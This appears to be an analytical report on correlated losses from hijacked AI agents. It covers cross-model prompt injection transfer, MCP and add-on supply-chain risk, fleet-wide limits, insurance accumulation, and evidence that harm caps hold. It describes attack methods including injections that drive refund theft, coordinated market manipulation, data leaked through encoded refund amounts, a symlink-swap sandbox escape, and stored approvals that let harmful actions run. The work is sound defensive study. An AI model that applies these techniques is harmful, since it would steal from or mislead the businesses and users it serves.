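A theft in August 2025 shows how much harm shared credentials can do without any prompt injection. Attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, access to its customers' Salesforce records, and spent about ten days copying data from those accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The tokens were genuine, so a customer who checked its own settings would have found nothing wrong. Narrower tokens would have reduced what each customer lost, but the thieves would still have had all the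 customers' tokens.

### The same average, a much worst year

Suppose each of the 10,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of being hijacked in a year, and each hijack costs £3,000. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.001 × £3,000 = £30,000 a year.

This is true whether or not the hijacks are connected, because averages simply add up. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, does depend on the connection. For *n* agents, each hijacked with probability *p* at a cost of *L*, it is

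*L* × √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' hijacks. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

| Correlation between two agents | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £30,000 | About £9,500 |
| 0.01 | £30,000 | About £95,000 |
| 1 | £30,000 | About £950,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing two agents, but 10,000 agents form almost 50 million pairs, and the small effects add up.

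If the hijacks are independent, the chance of losing more than £63,000 in a year is below 0.1 per cent, but if they are fully correlated, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of losing £30 million. A software company with £1 million in reserve that has promised to cover its customers' losses would easily survive a £63,000 loss, but a £30 million loss would bankrupt it. The average loss is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to work out which risk it faces.

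A good safety record doesn't offer much reassurance either. Independent hijacks would hit about ten shops a year, but a fully correlated fleet has a 99 per cent chance of going a decade without a hijack. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay on companies' use of AI, describes a similar problem with errors. AI can improve decisions on average while making employees' mistakes more alike, which raises the risk of a rare, extreme loss that ordinary productivity figures don't show.

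The rare, extreme losses matter most to whoever has to compensate all the shops, which could be the software company, its insurer or a payment company. That company could have to pay £30 million. A shop that bears its own loss still loses at most £3,000, even if the other 9,999 shops lose the same amount that week.

The calculation also treats the 0.1 per cent as fixed, but attackers work harder on bigger targets. An injection that works on every shop could be worth up to £30 million, so making all the agents the same could raise the average loss as well as the worst one.

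### Does one injection work on many models?

The best evidence comes from a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report trying 2,679 of the successful injections on all 13 models and two others.

| Model the injections had originally fooled | How often they worked on other models |
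|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An injection that fools a strong model is likely to fool a weaker one, but the reverse is rarely true. Some attacks needed very little adapting. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An earlier contest had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that one injection made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58 per cent of the behaviours tested, and made two models from other companies do so in 33 per cent.

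Only 44 injections in the newer test came from Opus 4.5, so the top row of the table is based on a small sample. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made the attacks transfer better. The models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for their successors.

The same test suggests that even identical agents won't always be hijacked together. Many injections that had fooled a model failed when Dziemian and colleagues tried them on it again, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If a web page had a 50 per cent chance of hijacking each of the 10,000 support agents, the shops would lose about £15 million instead of £30 million. That would still bankrupt the software company, and agents that returned to the page would give the attacker another chance.

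### Add-ons and tool servers

Agents that run on different models may still use the same tools. Many agents connect to them through *MCP servers*, programs that offer tools to agents using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that the security vendor Noma found that a typical large company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents.

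Ox Security's 2026 survey of software components, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, found prompt injection or similar tricks in 22 per cent of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, and instructions to send data out in 44 per cent of the flagged skills. Both figures cover only components that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how common these problems are among all MCP servers and skills. Ox sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the danger seeming serious.

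Its findings about who controls the servers may be more useful here. Ox could identify the owner of the source code for only 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of packages on npm, a large public library of software. It also found that 67 per cent of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers can't check the code. A publisher, or someone who has broken into its systems, could change what such a server sends to agents, and the change would reach every customer at once without anyone installing an update. To estimate the correlation, an operator would need to know how many agents share each server, which none of these figures measures.

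Add-ons that customers install themselves have a similar weakness. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that they come from the same public registries as ordinary software, so an attacker who takes over a registry or a developer's account can send a tampered add-on to everyone who uses it. The shared standard, MCP, can also have flaws. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* describes a design choice that let attackers run commands without logging in, and says the risk spread to other developers' software.

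### Harms that no single agent can cause

Multiplying one agent's limit by the number of hijacked agents gives the maximum total harm only if each agent's harm is separate. Suppose 10,000 people have agents that can each invest up to £3,000. An attacker buys shares in a tiny company, then hijacks all the agents and has each spend £3,000 on the same shares. No agent exceeds its limit, but together they spend £30 million, the price soars and the attacker sells. Other investors who bought at the inflated price also lose money, and nobody counted their losses when setting the limit for one agent.

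The ESRB, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, lists market manipulation by malicious actors among the dangers of AI (ESRB, 2025). Agents can also move a market without an attacker. The Global Treasurer's *AI Has Rendered Diversification Strategies Less Effective* describes a warning from the international Financial Stability Board that banks using similar models might all cut lending at once and make a downturn worse. Anyone who hijacked a model that many banks share might be able to cause this on purpose.

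A fleet of hijacked agents can also overwhelm a service. If each agent is limited to ten web page requests a minute, one agent can't overwhelm a site, but 10,000 could send a hospital's booking site 100,000 requests a minute. The site's owner has no control over the agents' limits.

Even ordinary damage may cost more to fix when it happens to many shops at once. The shop assumed that correcting a wrong reply costs £2. If 10,000 shops need extra staff in the same week, that help will cost more.

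### An old argument about monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security engineers made a similar argument about operating systems. They warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a *monoculture*, a farming term for growing a single crop. Since most desktop computers ran Windows, one flaw could expose nearly all of them to the same attack. They urged governments to treat that dominance as a security problem. A trade group whose members included Microsoft's rivals published the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on who paid for it.

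One of the seven, Bruce Schneier, returned to the debate in 2010 and described three flaws in their reasoning. First, computers that run the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and defences, so even a very successful worm infects only a small share of them. Second, diversity is expensive, and experts who secure one system well may protect a company better than less skilled staff who manage two. Third, a choice of two or three systems provides far less variety than the genes of a wild plant, and running several may help the attacker, who needs a flaw in only one of them to get into the network.

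The first objection only partly applies to agents. Companies may give the same model different tools and limits, and these differences greatly affect how much harm a hijack does. But 10,000 copies of one vendor's product with default settings differ very little. The second objection seems stronger. When a developer trains a shared model to resist a new attack, every customer benefits. A company that runs four models also has to test and secure all of them.

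Geer and his colleagues were mainly worried about attackers, but a monoculture can fail by accident too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

### How insurers treat accumulated losses

Insurers make money by covering many customers who are unlikely to make claims at the same time. They call the danger of many claims from one cause *accumulation risk*. If an insurer covered 100 software companies like the one in the example, and all their agents used the same model, a single injection could cost it £3 billion in the worst case. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that the industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims.

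A property insurer can reduce accumulation risk by insuring buildings in different regions, so that one storm doesn't hit them all. According to a Lockton Re and Armilla report described in Asia Insurance Review, this doesn't work for AI, because companies in unrelated industries may use the same system. For example, a bakery's agent and a law firm's agent might read the same poisoned page.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 26 insurance products with 55 threats and finds no public product that covers the combined losses when a failure at one model provider affects many insured companies. A premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. The paper also argues that companies should remove one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta before they look to insurance.

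Many insurers are choosing to leave AI out of their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers while they learn to model such losses. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in specialist policies, though recommending that insurers exclude the largest risks does little to serve that interest.

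An exclusion protects the insurer but doesn't reduce the loss. The software company would have to pay the £30 million itself, and if it couldn't, the shops would go unpaid. CSIS therefore proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb, much as it does for nuclear accidents.

Older insurance policies may leave it unclear who pays. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* gives the example of a theft like the one from Drift's customers, which could count as a cyber incident, an agent failure and an excluded liability claim all at once.

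### Limits on the whole fleet

A limit on what all the agents can do together may achieve less than expected. If each shop normally refunds £600 a day, the 10,000 shops refund £6 million. A fleet-wide cap has to be higher than that, say £7 million a day, so an attacker who used up the whole allowance for three days could still take £21 million and would also block honest refunds at every shop.

A better limit would apply to something that rarely happens in normal business, such as one person receiving large refunds. Suppose all the shops use one payment company, which caps each person's refunds at £100 a day across all of them. To take the full £10 million a day, the attacker would need 100,000 accounts. Few honest customers would reach the limit, and those who did could ask a shop's staff for help.

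The software company could also run its agents on several models. If it split them evenly among four, an injection that worked on only one would cost at most £7.5 million. Results from Gray Swan's contest suggest that this helps mainly against injections that fail on the strongest model, because those that work on it often work on the others too. Adding a weak model also gives attackers an easier target. Using different models doesn't help if the agents share a tool server or a store of tokens. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even when companies use different providers.

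Staged updates limit the damage from a bad add-on. The company could give each new version to 100 shops for three days before releasing it to the rest. A malicious version would then cost at most £300,000 if somebody noticed it before the wider release. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its 2024 failure. But an attacker can write an add-on that behaves well until every shop has it, and the delay also holds back urgent security fixes. Many agents also don't have a clear moment of updating. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* explains that they load skills and connect to tool servers while they work, depending on what they decide they need. To stage updates for these agents, the company would have to keep its own approved copies of add-ons, which it can't do with a tool that runs on somebody else's server.

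When prevention fails, a shared stop mechanism can shut down every agent at once. Salesloft and Salesforce did something like this on 20 August 2025, when they cancelled all of Drift's tokens, but the thieves had already copied the data by then. The payment company could refuse all refunds requested by the 10,000 agents.

A hijacked agent can use up its daily £1,000 within minutes. If an attacker hijacked the whole fleet at once and the payment company stopped the agents an hour later, the shops would already have lost £10 million. Limiting each agent to one £50 refund every ten minutes would reduce that hour's loss to about £3 million. The stop mechanism also needs strong protection, because an attacker who controlled it could halt refunds at 10,000 shops without hijacking any agents.

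### Who could enforce a limit across companies?

The software company can set limits for its own customers, but an attack on a popular model or tool server would also reach agents from other vendors. No vendor can count what its competitors' agents are doing. A limit across companies has to be enforced by a service that all the agents' actions pass through.

Payment companies and card networks can count payments to the same recipient from many different agents, so they could set a limit across agents. They would need to recognise which payments come from agents, or apply the limit to everyone. An attacker could also evade the limit by spreading payments across networks that don't share their counts. If tokens are stolen, the company that issued them can cancel them all. A model provider can block a known injection for all its customers, but it may not know what happens after an agent calls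 a tool, and it has no control over agents that run on other models.

Insurers could make companies adopt such limits. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that the price and availability of cover may come to depend on permission controls, human approval and monitoring. But an insurer can't refuse a payment while an attack is under way, and CSIS points out that insurers often don't know which models their customers use. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's, the London insurance market, to track exposure to AI across all its members, which would at least show how much depends on each provider.

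Governments can require companies to act together. US rules already require stock exchanges to halt trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The halt applies regardless of who is selling or why, so it would also stop hijacked agents. But it is triggered only by a fall in the whole market, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who used 10,000 agents to push up one small company's share price.

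## What evidence shows that a harm limit holds?

Suppose an insurer asks the online shop for evidence that one hijack of its support agent can't cost more than £4,200. The shop has to show what its payment service, mail service and database do when an attacker is choosing the agent's actions. The attack success rate in its model's system card would help the insurer estimate how often the agent will be hijacked, but not how much one hijack could cost.

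### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate usually mixes the model's behaviour with the effect of the controls around it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, separate the two by writing the rate as a product:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(runs | attempt) × P(success | runs).

The first term is the chance that the model tries the harmful action. The second is the chance that the agent's software then runs it without asking the user, and the third is the chance that the action achieves what the attacker wanted.

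One study tested 508 attacks from AgentDojo on agents that remembered which tools the user had already approved. Before the attack, each agent completed between 0 and 64 harmless tasks.

| Model | Harmless tasks beforehand | Tried the harmful action | Attempts that ran without a new approval | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 36.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 27.9% |
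| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64 | 47.6% | 99.5% | 35.1% |

After 64 tasks, Gemini tried the harmful action about half as often, but the attacks succeeded far more often because the stored approvals let nearly every attempt through.

In an assume-compromise argument, the attacker controls the agent, always tries, and chooses details that work. The first and last terms are therefore one, and only the middle term affects the result. Even the 0 per cent in that column understates the risk, because it means that every attempt needed the user's approval, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a failed attack. A shop that assumes its manager approves everything would count those attempts as successes.

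The first term also depends on how hard the attacker works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections against web agents. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49 per cent of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 2.05 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise each injection and make up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 31 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, reversing the models' ranking.

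Researchers also define a successful attack differently. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) counts attempted actions as successes, although his test software blocks them. In the Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack only if it satisfied every judge that applied, and one judge could require the agent to hide the attack from the user. An agent that leaked a file and then told the user might count as having resisted, even though the attacker would still have the file.

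### Putting an attacker in the model's place

The shop can test its limit directly by leaving the model out.

1. Engineers build a copy of the shop's systems with invented customers, and give each customer a phone number that appears nowhere else.
2. They replace the model with a program that testers control. It has the agent's tools, token and stored information, and the testers know all the shop's rules.
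3. For each harm on the shop's list, the testers try to cause as much of it as they can over three simulated days.
4. The engineers add up the loss from the payment service's records and the mail server's log, ignoring anything the agent reports about itself.
5. They repeat the attacks with the controls switched off.

The simulated days are important because a one-hour test wouldn't show whether the refund count resets at midnight. The test should report the largest loss rather than the share of attacks that worked, because one attack that takes £5,000 proves the £4,200 limit wrong even if the other 99 fail.

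Commey tested the ZTAC sandbox with scripted attacks and looked for *ground truth*, meaning reliable records of what happened. Every secret contained a unique string, and the test servers recorded every request they received. An attempted theft counted as successful if the string appeared in those records or in a reply to the attacker. Some attacks left a file for the developer's tools to run later. For most of these, the test software ran the tool outside the sandbox, as the developer would, and checked whether the attacker's code had worked. A few needed a real editor, so Commey checked only that the file contained the attacker's code, which is weaker evidence.

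All 74 attacks worked when tested on the agent with no defences. Without this test, an attack that failed because of a tester's typing mistake would look like one that a defence had stopped.

Searching logs for planted strings can still miss an encoded leak. If the testers encode a phone number in the amounts of three refunds, no log will contain the number itself, so they have to try to recover it from the amounts, as the attacker would.

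### Removing one defence at a time

Engineers can find out which defences the limit depends on by switching each one off and repeating the attacks. If the shop removes its refund cap and the loss doesn't rise, either another control is limiting refunds or the test never reached the cap.

Commey removed defences in 14 ways, and one result shows why removing them one at a time isn't enough. In one attack, a program left running in the background swapped a folder for a link just after ZTAC had checked it. One defence prevented links from being followed when files were opened, and another prevented programs from leaving anything running. The attack failed in all ten trials when Commey removed either defence alone, and succeeded in all ten when both were gone. Someone who removed only one at a time might have concluded that neither was necessary and deleted both.

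### What each kind of evidence can prove

Tests like these are only one kind of evidence that a limit holds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, including experiments, formal methods, expert judgement and records from real use. For a harm limit, five kinds of evidence seem most useful.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Assumption that could make it worthless |
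|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No sequence of actions breaks a stated rule | Every action passes through the software that applies the rule |
| Automated analysis of permissions | What the agent can reach | The map of connections is complete |
| Configuration audit | The controls exist and are switched on | The live system matches the audited one |
| Red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system) | An attack works, or a particular set of attacks fails | The testers try what a real attacker would |
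| Incident records | How similar systems have failed | Somebody noticed and reported the failures that matter |

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) formally proved that PocketFlow, a small framework for running agents, would carry out only permitted actions. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and treated the model as a procedure that might return any action. The agent could read files only in its workspace, use only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Unlike testing, the proof covers every possible sequence of actions.

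The proof doesn't cover code that reaches the network without going through PocketFlow. If one of the listed tools is a command line that can run anything, the proof is still correct but guarantees almost no protection.

A proof can also be correct without showing that any harm is limited. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the rules and proofs. In one set-up, where the models could see the program's code, they never filled in a record that one of the safety rules referred to. The rule was true only because that record was always empty, yet it passed all three checks meant to catch worthless rules. The shop would make the same mistake if it proved that no refund in a certain log exceeds £50, while the payment service recorded refunds somewhere else.

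Proved rules can block forbidden tool calls without making an agent much less useful. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), software with machine-checked proofs examined each tool call before it ran. Unprotected agents made at least 33 forbidden calls on a public benchmark, and protected ones made none. When the model received the reason for each refusal, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the protection.

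Automated analysis depends on an accurate map of the system. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust in agents, describes methods that measure an action's blast radius by following the connections in a graph of permissions. *AgentBound* (2025) describes software that works out which permissions an MCP server uses. The software's lists exactly matched human-written ones for only 28 of 48 servers.

Some connections are also easy to leave off the map. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may be unable to open confidential data but able to approve somebody else's access to it. Analysis tools also miss code in languages they don't support. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) traces how data moves through MCP servers written in any of three programming languages. These make up nearly 80 per cent of the servers in its dataset, but an operator whose server is written in another language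 would learn nothing about it from the analysis.

In a configuration audit, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked the details of each call, such as which account would receive a payment, against the operator's own rules. He then replaced a LangChain model's output with a fixed malicious request to change a merchant's payout account in a simulated shop, and the change went through.

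The audit applies to particular versions of the code with their default settings. A developer may have added the missing check, and Stripe's servers may do checks that the public code doesn't show. Conversely, a shop that passed an audit may no longer pass if somebody has changed the settings since.

An audit can also confirm that a control is present when the control doesn't work. Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, which refuses payments above a ceiling. An early version accepted "not a number" as an amount, a special value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Because this value did not count as above the ceiling, the software let the payment through. An auditor would have noted that the system had a payment ceiling, but Mellafe Zuvic found the flaw only when he tested 48 deliberately awkward requests.

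After its developer fixed it, ScopeGate refused all 48. He then let another model attack it for 40 rounds, telling the model why each request had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused every one. This is encouraging, but he tested his own system against only one attacker, and somebody who expects to steal money could keep trying for far more than 40 rounds.

Red-teaming also tends to miss slow attacks. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. Yang and colleagues' *MemoryDojo* has since begun to fill that gap. But the shop's three-day test would miss an attacker who takes £400 a day for three months.

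Incident records are most useful for disproving a limit, since a single £5,000 loss would show that the shop's £4,200 limit is wrong. Operators can also learn from other companies' incidents. Commey re-created ten disclosed attacks, and six got past the ordinary command sandbox. All six either left a harmful file in the workspace or wrote through a misleading link, so operators can see what to fix next. Commey didn't run the affected products, so they may behave differently.

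A clean record is much weaker evidence, because an operator who has seen no leaks may simply have no way of seeing them.

An audit and a direct test could be enough to show that the refund cap holds, because the payment service's records show exactly how much money was paid out. The claim that the agent has no way to send out customer records is much harder to support. The shop would need a map of every connection and testers who are good at finding the ones the engineers missed.

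### How a limit goes out of date

Evidence that a harm limit holds applies to the version of the agent that engineers tested, and agents change quickly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* contrasts agents with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose safety cases can rely on clear boundaries and stable designs.

Permissions tend to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that new features bring requests for more permissions, and that developers don't reduce permissions when they retire a feature.

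Even a small change to permissions can have unintended effects. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example about deleting files that also applies to refunds. Suppose the shop permits one refund on order 11 and one on order 12, and its software uses the first permission that fits. An engineer widens the permission for order 12, which comes first in the list, to cover either order. A hijacked agent can now refund order 11 twice, and an honest agent that refunds order 11 first can't then refund order 12.

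Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that identifies changes that keep every existing job working. It approved all 21 such changes in a set of 51 and rejected the other 30. But it would also approve raising a limit from one email to two, because no honest job depends on the lower limit. A team that checks only whether existing jobs still work would therefore miss the changes that matter most for the harm limit.

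Some permissions grow without an engineer changing anything. Many coding agents remember what their users approve, so they don't have to ask again. Zhang and colleagues measured how many actions that once needed approval could run without it after 64 harmless programming tasks.

| Agent | What one approval covers | Actions that no longer needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% |
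| Gemini CLI | Any use of the same command | 84% |
| Codex | Commands that begin the same way | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact same command | 11% |

Goose reached 100 per cent after a single task, so a harm limit that engineers measured on a fresh copy could be out of date after that copy's first task.

In the AgentDojo tests, limiting each approval to the exact item the user had approved cut GPT-4.1's attack success rate from 27.9 to 2.9 per cent. Some attacks still worked because a later task could involve the same item for a different purpose. Making approvals expire after each task reduced the rate to zero, but the user then had to approve everything again in the next task. Few systems seem to have solved this. *Always-On Agents* found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to let them expire or to withdraw them as circumstances change.

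Better models weaken some limits much more than others. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a credential the system never issued can't be misused, however clever the agent is. That seems right unless the agent can find a credential elsewhere, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. A sandbox that relies on nobody finding a flaw in its software gets weaker as models get better at finding flaws, so last year's failed escape attempts are poor evidence that it will contain this year's model.

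For the shop, a sensible plan would tie each kind of change to a test.

| What changes | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Somebody adds a tool or widens a permission | Redo the list of effects, including combinations with the old tools |
| The agent has stored new approvals | Clear them, or repeat the hijack test with them in place |
| A more capable model comes out, even if the shop doesn't use it | Repeat the attempts to escape the sandbox and hide data |
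| A supplier updates the payment or mail service | Test the caps again |
| Another company reports an attack on a similar agent | Try the same method |
| Nothing, for three months | Run all the tests anyway |

The last row covers changes that the shop can't see, such as a trusted domain's registration expiring. The refund test needs no model and could run automatically before every software release.

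### What guidance asks operators to show

Published guidance for agents mostly recommends controls rather than proof of a maximum loss. David C aligns his advice for the National Cyber Security Centre with TS 104 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI. He recommends making developers aware of prompt injection, constraining the system with safeguards outside the model, making injection harder and monitoring for attacks. A company could do all of this without estimating how much harm a hijack could do. But he also advises reconsidering the use of a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, and that is hard to judge without some estimate of the harm.

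The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* recommends restricting an agent's access to reduce its blast radius, but doesn't ask companies to measure it. It says that safeguards will need "continuous reassessment through rigorous evaluation" and that many agent security problems still lack standard tests. For the infrastructure around the agent, it points to existing standards, including several from NIST.

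*Agent Audit* (2026) describes OWASP's top ten for agents as a list of threats and presents software that checks an agent's code and settings against all ten categories. A clean result would mean that the software found none of the problems it can detect. The shop couldn't tell from that result how much a hijack could cost.

Amazon and SANS specialists, in guidance summarised by Help Net Security, recommend tracking "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before the controls contain it. This helps show how long a hijack might last, but a limit needs to be based on the longest time, not the average. The specialists also advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before adjusting the rules that detect attacks. During that month, the shop shouldn't count on detection to shorten a hijack.

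### How published claims are worded

Several research papers make assume-compromise claims and state the assumption in strong terms. Commey assumes the attacker controls everything inside the sandbox, "as if a prompt injection had succeeded completely". Moon and Varshney argue that "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." *AID-Guard* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, assumes that "the adversary may fully control the planner, agent, and subagents". It also names the components whose failure would defeat its protection, including the gateway that checks requests and the database that records current permissions.

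These claims describe actions that the controls prevent. Neither Commey nor Moon and Varshney estimate how much the agent could still harm its owner through the actions it is allowed. In the payment protocol AP2, the limit the customer signs caps the loss. Shivakumar and colleagues do give a number, because their example policy lets an agent send a report to one person once. To turn that into a harm limit, the operator would still have to work out how much harm one wrongly sent report could do.
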